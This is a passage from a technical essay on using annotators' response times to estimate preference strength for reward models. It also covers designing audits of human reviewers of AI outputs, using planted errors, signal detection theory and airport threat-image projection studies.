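For comparisons, researchers place the boundaries at +b (choose the first response) and −b (choose the second), and evidence starts at zero. This is the diffusion model from the earlier sections with a neutral start and a boundary separation of 2b. The drift rate v is now the difference between the values that the annotator places on the two responses. With s = 1 and choices coded as +1 or −1, the earlier formulas for a neutral start become

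mean choice = tanh(bv)

mean decision time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Dividing the first line by the second removes it:

mean choice / mean decision time = v/b

Choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model with every reward multiplied by 2b, so we can infer only the product bv from them. If we also know b, we can calculate how strong the preference is.

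Response times add the most information to choices when preferences are strong. With b = 1, annotators choose the first response 98.2% of the time if v = 2 and 99.8% of the time if v = 3, so the two values of v would be hard to tell apart from a hundred choices. The mean decision time is about a third shorter when v = 3 (0.33, compared with 0.48 when v = 2).

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a learning method based on this relation. The system asks a person to choose between pairs of options and tries to find the best option within a fixed amount of time. For each pair, it divides the average choice by the average decision time, then fits a linear model to the results. In the paper's example, customers of an online shop skip nearly every product, so their choices are almost all the same, but a quick skip suggests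 more dislike than a slow one. In simulations based on three real data sets, the system picked the wrong option significantly less often when it used response times.

The method works without an estimate of b as long as b is constant. Dividing every preference by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so v/b is enough to find one person's favourite. Not knowing b becomes a problem when b varies, either because the data come from many people or because one person's caution changes.

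*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) extends the approach to other decision-making models that use response times.

### Results with simulated times

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapted the idea to the neural networks that developers use as reward models. The training data for these networks rarely contains the same pair twice, so they have to predict the average decision time for each pair, and the prediction will be partly wrong. If the reward is simply the average choice divided by the predicted time, a prediction 20% too low makes the reward 25% too high.

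Their solution starts with a rough reward estimate, r₀, which can come from choices alone. With Y for the choice, T for the measured decision time and t for the predicted one, the training procedure finds the reward difference r that minimises the average of

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

The middle term corrects for the error in t. If t is 20% too low and r₀ is 10% too low, the final estimate is only 2.5% too high. Sawarni and colleagues prove that small errors in the predicted times have little effect on the result. They also prove that, for linear rewards, the error of a choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows much more slowly.

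All the tests used simulated response times. One test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 comparisons of AI-generated images, but an existing reward model and the diffusion model generated both the choices and the times. In another test, with a boundary of 2.5, the new method halved the squared error of the estimated rewards, from 20.2 to 10.1. The resulting decisions improved less. Regret, the reward lost by picking the wrong option, fell from 0.38 to 0.31.

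ResponseRank, by Kaufmann and colleagues, makes weaker assumptions. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to assign larger reward differences to the faster ones. It uses only the order of the times, so a single very long or very short time has little effect. In simulations, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match a model trained on choices alone. When a diffusion model generated the times, accuracy in predicting choices rose only from 76.3% to 77.7%.

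In the same simulations, each annotator worked at a different general speed, and these differences affected accuracy. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked all the response times together instead of separately for each annotator, accuracy fell to 69.9%, which is worse than ignoring the times.

Sun, Xu and Wei (May 2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a model to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples, without retraining. They prove that a simplified version of their model cannot do this reliably from choices alone. In simulations with preferences unlike those in the training data, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4% to 87.5%. With preferences similar to those in the training data, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

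Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate the average preference in a group of anonymous people who each make as few as one choice. Choices alone can give this average the wrong sign. Suppose 30% of annotators strongly prefer response A (v = 2) and 70% slightly prefer response B (v = −0.5). The average preference is 0.25 in favour of A, but with b = 1 annotators choose A only 48% of the time. Dividing the average choice by the average response time would not correct the sign, because the average choice already favours B.

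Echenique and colleagues instead weight each choice by its decision time. With b = 1, an answer after 0.2 units of time has a weight of about 4.0, one after 0.5 has a weight of 1.0, and one after 1 has a weight of 0.16, so the first answer counts 25 times as much as the last. They prove that the weighted average approaches the true average preference as the data grow if everyone has the same boundary, which they estimate from the response times.

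### Results with real times

Three of these methods have also had a test on times from real people, and only one of those tests involved AI responses.

Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum today and ten dollars after a delay of up to a year. They estimated the average weights that people gave to money and to delay, treated the two weights as a vector, and compared its direction with a target calculated from each person's own choices. With 5,000 choices, the estimate from choices alone was about 6.5 degrees away from the target. Adding response times reduced this to about 3.6 degrees, though both estimates were close to the target.

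Sun and colleagues used choices that 42 people made between pairs of snacks, where the participant would receive one of the two snacks at random. Given 16 examples from an unfamiliar group of participants, GPT-2 correctly predicted 70.5% of further choices with response times and 63.1% without them. With only four examples, the gain from response times was 2.4 percentage points.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran the test closest to real reward-model training. They used MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons of AI responses with four annotations each, from 227 annotators, which also records how long each annotation took. They compared times only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length, but still concluded that response time was "not a useful signal of preference strength" in this data set. Agreement among the four annotators was a much better signal. Using agreement instead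 of response time raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the choice-only model.

Their explanation is that the recorded time covers more than the choice. Annotators also rated how helpful, truthful and harmless the responses were, said how strong their preference was and gave reasons for it. This is plausible because a person with a clear preference might have more to write. But the result would also make sense if many of the fast annotations were careless.

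The evidence that response times improve reward models for text comes from simulations. The successful tests on real response times used short choices about money and snacks, where there was little to read.

### When haste looks like a strong preference

Suppose Anna and Ben both slightly prefer the first of two responses (v = 0.5). Anna is careful (b = 1) and Ben is in a hurry (b = 0.25). Times are in minutes and exclude reading.

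| Annotator | Chooses the first response | Mean decision time | Strength from choices and times (v/b) | Strength from choices alone (bv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 73.1% | 55 s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 56.2% | 4 s | 2 | 0.125 |

A method that assumes b = 1 for everyone estimates Anna's preference correctly but overestimates Ben's by a factor of four, even though their preferences are identical and his choices are nearly random. The choice-only method underestimates Ben's preference because it treats his inconsistency as near indifference. An auditor would need to check Ben's labels, yet they would have the most influence on a reward model trained on v/b.

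Random clicking is less dangerous than this example may suggest, because it adds noise without pushing the reward model in any particular direction. If someone flips a coin after four seconds, the average choice is zero, and so is the estimated preference. The noise is large when the method gives fast answers extra weight.

Consistent shortcuts inflate the estimated strength of a preference. Suppose an annotator always picks the longer response after three seconds. The average choice is +1 in favour of the longer response and the average time is 0.05 minutes, so the estimated strength is 1/0.05 = 20, which is 40 times Anna's. The reward model would learn that people strongly prefer longer responses.

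Reading time complicates the comparison. If Anna and Ben both read for 30 seconds and the analyst forgets to subtract it, Anna's estimated strength falls to 0.32 and Ben's to 0.22, so he no longer looks more convinced than she does. A hasty annotator is easiest to mistake for a convinced one when they also skip the reading. Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in the assumed non-decision time hardly affect their method, but the error is large when an annotator skips a whole minute of reading.

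### How well the methods protect themselves

Sawarni and colleagues assume one boundary and one reward function for all annotators. Their loss is robust to errors in the predicted times, but this does not address annotators needing different amounts of evidence. If Anna and Ben each label half of all pairs at random, the method divides their pooled average choice by their pooled average time, which gives 0.59. This is close to the true 0.5 because pooling keeps Ben's very short times from dominating. The error is larger when hasty annotators mostly label certain kinds of material. If only people like Ben label long technical answers, the estimated strength of preferences about those answers will be close to 2.

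Sun and colleagues fix the boundaries at ±½ and average choices and times over several annotators of the same type. This has the same advantage as pooling, as long as the averages include careful annotators. Sun and colleagues point out that the boundary can be absorbed into the person's preferences, which is harmless when all annotators of one type are equally cautious. Otherwise, differences in caution appear in the model as differences in preferences.

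The method of Echenique and colleagues fails less obviously. They prove that if boundaries differ, their estimate of the common boundary approaches the lowest one in the group. With equal numbers of annotators like Anna and Ben, it would approach Ben's boundary, 0.25. The weights would then suit Ben's response times, and Anna's much slower answers would receive almost no weight. The estimated average preference would be about 0.25, half the true value.

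This problem is worse when careful and hurried people disagree. If Anna's drift rate were −1 and Ben's stayed at 0.5, the true average would be −0.25, in favour of the second response. The estimate would still be about +0.25, because it would reflect Ben's preference and not Anna's. Echenique and colleagues say that differences in the boundary are "not harmless" and suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as each type of task or pool of annotators. That would help if Ben were in a pool of hurried people, but not if he were in a pool of careful ones.

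ResponseRank protects best against people like Ben because it never compares his times with Anna's. However fast he is in general, only his fastest answers count as his strongest preferences. This does not help with an annotator who evaluates some pairs and clicks through others, because her lapses are her fastest answers and so rank as her strongest preferences. In the MultiPref test, the rankings contained at most two comparisons. If half of an annotator's labels were lapses, about half of her two-comparison rankings would pair a lapse with a genuine evaluation and treat the lapse as the stronger preference.

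Kaufmann and colleagues mention that analysts could also rank times separately within each labelling session. That would remove any general increase in speed from one session to the next, but lapses scattered through a single session would remain.

### Telling a strong preference from a careless answer

One label and its time cannot settle the question. A careful annotator with b = 1 would be as fast as Ben if her preference were extremely strong, with v = 16. The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone asks again:

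| Annotator | b | v | Mean decision time | Makes the same choice twice | Agrees with a careful annotator who has the same preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, slight preference | 1 | 0.5 | 55 s | 61% | 61% |
| Careful, very strong preference | 1 | 16 | 4 s | 100% | 100% |
| Hurried, slight preference | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 s | 51% | 53% |

Repeated pairs therefore separate haste from conviction well. Showing an annotator twenty of her fastest pairs a second time would usually be enough, because she would repeat nearly all her choices if the preferences were strong and only about half if she had been hurrying. Repeats also make it possible to estimate b. Choices give bv and the ratio gives v/b, so

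v = √(bv × v/b)

b = √(bv ÷ v/b)

For Ben, these give √(0.125 × 2) = 0.5 and √(0.125 ÷ 2) = 0.25, which are the true values. A precise estimate would take far more than twenty repeats, and his caution and preferences would have to stay the same throughout. People may also remember what they chose, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Spacing out the repeats and swapping the positions of the two responses would reduce this problem, and swapping would also expose someone who always clicks on the left.

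Repeated pairs do not catch an annotator who always picks the longer response, because she makes the same choice every time. To catch her, an analyst needs pairs with a known answer, the equivalent of planted errors in a review queue. The likely shortcut must fail on these pairs, as it does when a long response with an obvious factual mistake appears next to a short correct one. An annotator with a strong preference for accuracy and one who goes by length would both answer quickly, but only the first would be right. This method does not work for questions without a known answer, such as which of two poems is better.

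Agreement between annotators covers more of the data and can help show whether fast answers reflect strong preferences or haste. The answers compared have to be equally fast relative to each annotator's usual speed, and on texts of similar length. If fast answers reflect strong preferences, other annotators should agree with them more often than with slow answers. If they reflect haste, agreement should be lower, and for a group of pure guessers it would be 50%. When the data contain both kinds of fast answer, the effects could cancel out and leave agreement about the same at every speed, so an analyst should also look at each annotator separately.

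Filtering annotators by agreement has two weaknesses. It would remove people with unusual but sincere tastes, whose minority preferences Echenique and colleagues are trying to include. It can also miss careless annotators who agree with each other because they use the same shortcut. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) raise the related concern that stress may shift the judgements of annotators working under the same conditions in the same direction. Collecting more labels would then not average out the shift, and agreement checks would not reveal it. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data on it yet, but a tight deadline could plausibly shift a whole team's caution in this way.

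### Which data sets record times

These checks depend on what the data sets record. Echenique and colleagues write that standard data sets for training language models do not yet log response times. MultiPref does, but its times include time spent on the additional questions. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference data sets often contain timestamps, less reliably include annotator identifiers, and usually lack information on breaks, workload and time on task.

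Echenique, Fallah and Jordan note that experiments often contain timestamps from which researchers can recover response times, even if nobody planned to analyse them. For preference labels, the gap between two consecutive submissions by the same person gives only an upper limit on the time spent on the second, because it may include breaks. Measuring this gap requires an annotator identifier to show which submissions came from the same person.

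*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, puts the time annotators spend on each pair at between ten seconds and five minutes. Much of this thirtyfold range probably comes from differences in the length of the texts. Most of these times are also longer than the decision times in psychologists' tests of the diffusion model, so even complete records would not guarantee that v/b has the meaning the formula gives it.

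The richest public record of annotator behaviour comes from an image-labelling task. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 people each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories such as cats and trucks. The dataset records their answers in order, their response times and ten attention checks per person. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but it changed considerably within a session for some annotators, and some of those who failed the attention checks were close to chance for most of the session. Since the correct category is known, researchers could use these data to measure how often unusually fast labels are wrong, and whether that rate differs between attentive and inattentive people. The result might not carry over to preferences, because comparing two essays takes much longer than recognising a cat.

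No published study appears to have removed preference labels because of their response times and then measured the effect on a reward model. The closest proposals use consistency instead of response times. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving out annotators whose consistency falls below a threshold, dropping questions on which most annotators are inconsistent, or treating the reward model's predictions as less certain for such questions. They also recommend building consistency checks into data collection, so that developers can rewrite a bad question and ask it again.

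*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unselected preference pairs to a small initial set barely improved performance, whereas performance rose steadily when the developers selected the pairs they added. They did not use response times to select pairs, so this result does not show whether fast labels should be removed.

Removing the fastest 10% of labels could do harm, because it would discard the clearest preferences along with careless answers, and nobody knows the proportions. MultiPref has four annotations for each pair, so researchers could use it for a first test. Among texts of similar length, they could check whether an annotator's fastest labels agree with the other three annotators' labels more or less often than her slower ones do. They could then train one reward model without the fastest labels and another without an equal number of randomly chosen labels, and compare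 the two models separately on pairs where all four annotators agreed and pairs where they did not. If the first model did better, it would be more useful to interpret speed as carelessness in that data set, and if it did worse, the fast labels would have been worth keeping.

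## How an audit of reviewers would work

An audit of reviewers has to show whether their verdicts depend on output quality and, if not, why. Ordinary review logs rarely contain enough information for this, so the organisation has to decide what to record, and what to add to the review queue, before the audit begins.

### Preparing the review queue

The auditor needs an accurate start and end time for each decision. The clock should start when the whole output is on the screen and stop when the reviewer clicks "approve" or "reject". Comments and follow-up questions should come after that click. The software should also record when the reviewer opens a file or switches to another window. The auditor can then separate decision time from time spent on loading, interruptions and writing.

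The auditor also has to plant errors in some outputs, because approval times do not show which way the evidence pointed. Planted errors make both the drift rate on flawed outputs and the reviewer's quality sensitivity identifiable. The software has to block any planted error that a reviewer approves, and developers have to keep the planted outputs out of the training data.

Planted errors should range from obvious to subtle. Suppose a reviewer's drift rate is −1 for ordinary flaws and −3 for obvious ones. The reviewer from the earlier tables who starts nine-tenths of the way to approval misses 55% of ordinary flaws but only 17% of obvious ones, because strong evidence overcomes her head start. The reviewer who approves half of all outputs without looking misses 52% of ordinary flaws and 50% of obvious ones. An auditor who planted only ordinary flaws could hardly distinguish the two reviewers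 by their verdicts. With obvious flaws, the auditor can distinguish them without response times. For a neutral reviewer, the catch rate on obvious flaws also roughly equals the share of outputs she looks at.

The auditor should show the reviewer some outputs without the AI's recommendation. Comparing these with similar outputs that carry a recommendation shows how much the recommendation changes the way the reviewer accumulates evidence, as in the air traffic experiments by Strickland and colleagues. When the AI suggests a label, the software can easily hide it. A code change is itself a recommendation, but the auditor can still hide the agent's summary and its assurance that everything works. A reviewer who catches flaws only when the summary is hidden has the skill to find them but defers to the agent.

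### Fitting and checking the models

Before collecting data, the auditor should test parameter recovery on simulated careful, hasty and blind reviewers, using the planned numbers of good outputs and planted errors. If the fitted parameters do not distinguish the three types of reviewer, the auditor needs more planted errors or a simpler question.

The auditor should then fit several models to the real data, including the ordinary diffusion model, a version with lapses and, for long reviews, a search model that lets the reviewer quit early. Each diffusion model must have the same boundary separation and starting point for good and planted outputs. That way, the auditor can use hundreds of good outputs to estimate these shared parameters, and needs the few planted errors mainly to estimate the drift rate on flawed outputs.

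The auditor can check the fit by simulating reviews from the fitted model and comparing them with the real record on approval rates and on the fast and slow ends of the response times for each verdict. A harder test is to fit the model without some of the planted errors and then predict which reviewers will miss them. If the model predicts these misses no better than each reviewer's past catch rate does, it adds little to the audit, however well it fits the response times.

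The audit should report a range for each reviewer's quality sensitivity, because a single estimate can look more certain than it is. If Ben's estimate is 0.25 but the true value probably lies between −0.1 and 0.6, a manager can see from the range that Ben needs more testing.

### How many errors to plant

If 2% of 500 outputs are flawed, the auditor has ten informative cases. A reviewer who catches five of them has an estimated catch rate of 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. If she catches 50 of 100, the interval narrows to between 40% and 60%.

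Ten planted errors can still rule out complete rubber-stamping. A reviewer who rejects 3% of outputs at random would catch two or more of the ten only about 3.5% of the time, so one with that rejection rate who catches five is almost certainly responding to quality. Showing that a reviewer is rubber-stamping takes more data. A reviewer who catches none of the ten could have a true catch rate as high as 31%. To show with 95% confidence that her catch rate is below 5%, she would have to miss 59 planted errors in a row, which would take 2,950 reviews at a planting rate of 2%.

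Auditing a whole team takes far fewer planted errors per person than auditing one reviewer. Planting ten for each of fifty reviewers would measure the team's catch rate to within about five percentage points, but would reveal little about any one member.

Planting errors more often gives faster results but changes how reviewers behave, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. They also take longer to report that no target is present, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Frequent planted errors would therefore probably make reviewers look more careful than they usually are.

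### Planted weapons in airport security

Airports have long used planted errors. Their X-ray systems occasionally project a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the image of a passenger's bag, then tell the security officer whether the weapon was real. Many countries require this, and airports use the results to identify weak performers (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

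Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. They calculated the reliability of each officer's catch rate, meaning the share of the differences between officers that reflects real differences rather than chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

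k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This formula closely matched the data. On average, officers had to see 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the individual.

By the same formula, ten planted images would give a reliability of only about 0.16. If reviewers of AI outputs differ as much as the officers did, an auditor who plants errors in 2% of outputs would need 10,700 reviews per person to reach a reliability of 0.8. The auditor would need fewer if reviewers differ more, which seems likely when some evaluate carefully and others hardly look.

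Officers' catch rates on planted images predicted how well they detected real objects. Buser and colleagues compared these rates with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle weapons through in their bags. An officer whose catch rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But officers caught a smaller share of the real objects than of the planted ones, so the catch rate was better for comparing officers than for estimating how many real weapons would get through.

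At the airport, catch rates rose over the four years until many officers were close to the maximum, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Officers may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. They also warn that officers who only encounter planted weapons may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no planted image. Officers at this airport who caught a planted weapon had to inspect the image again without it. A code reviewer who catches a planted error should likewise have to review the original change.

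Some planted images look artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 officers on images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the weapon lay at an odd angle to the other objects, which made it easier to spot. The paper estimates that without this flaw, officers would have missed 12.8% of weapons instead of 11.7%. Leaving out the simplest bags had a larger effect, lowering the catch rate by about ten percentage points. An auditor who plants errors only in short, tidy outputs would similarly overestimate how many flaws reviewers catch in complicated ones.

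### Simpler measures

The simplest measure is a time cutoff, which flags any review too short for someone to have read the output. It can find lapses, but it wrongly flags fast experts and misses reviewers who look for a long time without noticing flaws. The catch rate on planted errors more directly measures what the auditor cares about, but a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The airport study had this weakness because the system did not record false alarms in a usable form.

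Signal detection theory corrects for this by using verdicts on both good and flawed outputs. Let H be the share of flawed outputs that a reviewer rejects, F the share of good outputs that she rejects, and Z the function that converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ · (Z(H) + Z(F))

The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination and is zero when the reviewer rejects good and flawed outputs equally often. The second, c, measures bias, and a positive value here means that she is reluctant to reject. The table shows both quantities for five reviewers from the earlier tables.

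| Reviewer | Rejects flawed outputs | Rejects good outputs | d′ | c | Mean decision time on good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95.3% | 4.7% | 3.3 | 0 | 1.36 s |
| Hurried | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.2 | 0 | 0.23 s |
| Weak evidence | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.2 | 0 | 2.08 s |
| Head start | 45.2% | 0.2% | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.29 s |
| Blind to quality | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0 | 1.7 | 1.36 s |

Signal detection theory identifies the blind reviewer without response times, but it cannot distinguish the hurried reviewer from the one with weak evidence. The hit rate also needs a correction when a reviewer catches every planted error or none, because its z-score is then infinite.

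*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used signal detection theory to examine AI advice. In the study, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some received recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time, some could explore the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation, and others had no help. Recommendations lowered the response criterion, c, by 0.19 to 0.34, so people needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, so a study that measured only performance would have missed the change.

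Benk and Miller measured how readily people said "present", whatever the AI had recommended, not how readily they agreed with it, so the shift in c is not quite a lean towards approval. Each person also made only 20 judgements. People who knew more about the task discriminated better but were no less biased, which Benk and Miller take as a sign that expertise gives no protection. But their participants were laypeople, so the result may not apply to professional reviewers.

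Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured whether people can tell right advice from wrong, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. They combined 41,809 choices from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. With these rates as H and F, d′ is about 0.4 and c about 0.6. People were poor at telling right advice from wrong and tended to reject both, which is the opposite of rubber-stamping. This is probably partly because they had their own opinion to defend, whereas reviewers who approve AI outputs seldom have to give one.

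Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than having the AI advise a person, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and it required the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Someone who records an answer before seeing the AI's cannot be rubber-stamping it, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that these answers also give auditors a record to check. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake. This is a serious drawback if review is meant to catch the AI's errors. The method also suits labels and diagnoses better than code, which a reviewer can't rewrite from scratch.

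An auditor can't tell from the bias measure c whether a reviewer treats the AI's opinion as evidence or sometimes defers to it blindly. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, had people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Of the seven possible strategies they compared with the results, the two least efficient came closest to matching people's discrimination. They point out that any strategy that makes people tend to agree with an aid will shift their bias towards its answer, even tossing a coin whenever they disagree with it.

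### What response times add

Once planted errors are in place, an auditor can detect rubber-stamping without timing anyone. Response times can still make each planted error more informative. Suppose the auditor already knows a neutral reviewer's boundary separation and non-decision time from her other reviews. With s = 1, the statistical information that one planted error provides about her drift rate is

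from the verdict alone: (a²/4) · (1 − tanh²(va/2))

from the verdict and the time: the mean decision time

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* compares the same two quantities for choices between products. For the careful reviewer, they are 0.41 without response times and 1.36 with them, so one timed planted error provides about as much information as three untimed ones. With ten planted errors, the margin of error on her drift rate of −1 would be about 0.5 with response times and 1.0 without them. If a flaw is so subtle that her drift rate is zero, both quantities equal 2.25 and timing adds no information. These figures assume the model is correct, so they show the most that timing could contribute.

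Response times can also help explain why reviewers miss flaws. They distinguish reviewers who hurry, and need more time or a shorter queue, from those who have weak evidence, and need training or a more informative screen. Two peaks in a reviewer's response times would suggest that she skips some outputs, in which case she may need breaks or a shorter queue.

Decision times might also give an earlier warning than catch rates. Suppose the careful reviewer lowers her boundary separation from 3 to 2. Her catch rate falls from 95% to 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that decline, the auditor would need about 230 planted errors before the change and 230 after it, or about 11,500 reviews in each period if 2% of reviews contain planted errors. Her mean decision time falls from 1.36 to 0.76 seconds, which would usually be clear after fifty reviews in each period.

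However, if practice doubled her drift rates and her boundaries stayed at 3, her decision time would fall almost as far, to 0.75 seconds, and her catch rate would rise to 99.8%. A drop in response times is therefore a reason to check her rejections of good outputs and plant more errors, but it isn't by itself a sign of carelessness.

No published study appears to have compared sequential sampling models with catch rates, time cutoffs or signal detection theory for identifying rubber-stampers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors and watching for several warning signs, such as fewer disagreements with the agent and fewer requests for information when the stakes rise, but they do not test which works best.

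*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest evidence. In its two experiments, 159 and 316 people solved logic puzzles for twenty minutes, some with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who relied too much on the AI were faster on average, so speed was somewhat informative about over-reliance. But over-reliance in the first half of the session also predicted over-reliance in the second half. To be useful, a model that uses response times would have to predict a reviewer's future misses better than their past misses do. An organisation that already plants errors could test this with its own records.

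### What a flag means for one person

When rubber-stampers are rare, many of the people an audit flags will be innocent. Suppose that 10 of 200 reviewers are rubber-stampers who catch 5% of planted errors, and that the other 190 catch half. If the auditor flags everyone who catches at most two of ten planted errors, the audit will flag nearly all of the rubber-stampers but also about ten of the other reviewers, so about half of the flags will be wrong. Retesting everyone flagged with ten new planted errors and the same cutoff would leave fewer than one wrongly flagged person on average.

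Retesting reviewers who fail guards against bad luck but not against a flawed test. If the planted errors concern security and a reviewer's expertise is in design, she will fail again. Someone else should also check the planted errors she missed, because she may have had a good reason to approve them.

An audit that relies on time is particularly likely to misjudge experts and slow readers. Experts may review quickly enough to fall below a cutoff. People who read in a second language or use a screen reader may have long and variable response times, which auditors using the model can mistake for caution and weak evidence. Auditors can reduce both problems by comparing people with their own earlier records and by giving more weight to whether they catch planted errors than to their speed.

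The job's incentives may also cause rubber-stamping. The model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that accepting an AI's advice can be rational even for someone more accurate than the AI, because working out the answer takes effort. Suppose a reviewer is right 95% of the time and the AI 90%, and she earns a dollar for each correct verdict. Checking earns her an extra five cents on average, so she will stop checking if avoiding the effort is worth more than that to her. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions. An organisation that finds many rubber-stampers should examine its targets and pay before blaming individuals.

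### Reviewers who wait before clicking

Reviewers who know that someone is timing them may decide at once and then wait before clicking. In the diffusion model, a wait after the decision is part of non-decision time (t0), so it should raise t0 and not change the boundary separation.

This works only if the wait is always the same length. Suppose a reviewer with a boundary separation of 3 and a drift rate of 1 adds an average of nine seconds to each review, with a standard deviation of three seconds. The EZ-diffusion formulas would then give a boundary separation of 5.4, which would make her look more cautious than she is, and a drift rate of 0.56. Non-decision time would rise by six seconds instead of nine, and she would appear to weigh the evidence for 4.4 seconds instead of 1.4.

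A long non-decision time may reflect honest care rather than deliberate delay. Lerche and Voss note in *Speed–accuracy manipulations and diffusion modeling* that telling people to be accurate typically lengthens it.

Psychologists have studied a related kind of faking with the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task that people can manipulate by changing their speed or making deliberate errors. In *Trying to separate the wheat from the chaff*, Röhner and Ewers (2015) used the diffusion model to compare faked and honest results. Researchers had assumed that faking would affect the measures based on boundary separation and non-decision time. Faking had no effect on the non-decision measure, and it affected the boundary measure only when participants had learned how to fake and were aiming for low scores. This is only weak evidence against the expected pattern, because both measures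 were differences between two phases of the test, so an equal delay in both phases would have cancelled out.

People also fake in different ways. In *IAT faking indices revisited*, Röhner, Holden and Schütz (2022) found that fakers slowed down or made more errors in different parts of the test depending on the score they wanted. In *Lying on the Dissection Table*, Röhner, Thoss and Schütz (2022) trained classifiers to detect faking, in some cases using diffusion-model measures. The classifiers' success ranged from chance to nearly perfect, depending on the conditions. In one of the worst cases, only 45% of the people flagged had faked, although half of the sample had. In a workplace where few people fake, the percentage of flagged people who had faked would be lower.

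Planting errors in the outputs is a better defence than looking for suspicious delays, because a reviewer who waits ten seconds without looking at the output catches no more planted errors than one who clicks immediately.

### Consent and fairness

Timing people's decisions is a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that reviewers may try to improve their scores instead of their reviews. For instance, if an employer rewards a low approval rate, reviewers can lower theirs by rejecting good outputs.

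Reviewers should know before an audit starts that it includes planted errors, what the software records, who can see the results and how long the organisation keeps them. They do not need to know which outputs are planted. The airport officers knew that the system was monitoring them, and its data still showed useful differences between them. Telling reviewers may make them more careful during the audit, so the results could overstate the quality of their usual work, but the organisation also wants more careful reviews.

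Consent means little if people can lose their jobs for refusing. An organisation can make the audit less intrusive by reporting only team results, unless it has a specific reason to examine one person, and by deleting detailed activity logs after the analysis. Anyone it examines should be able to see the planted errors they missed, explain their decisions and ask for another test. A missed error can justify a break or a second reviewer straight away, because these steps do little harm if the flag is mistaken. Discipline or dismissal requires much stronger evidence, and response times alone are not enough.
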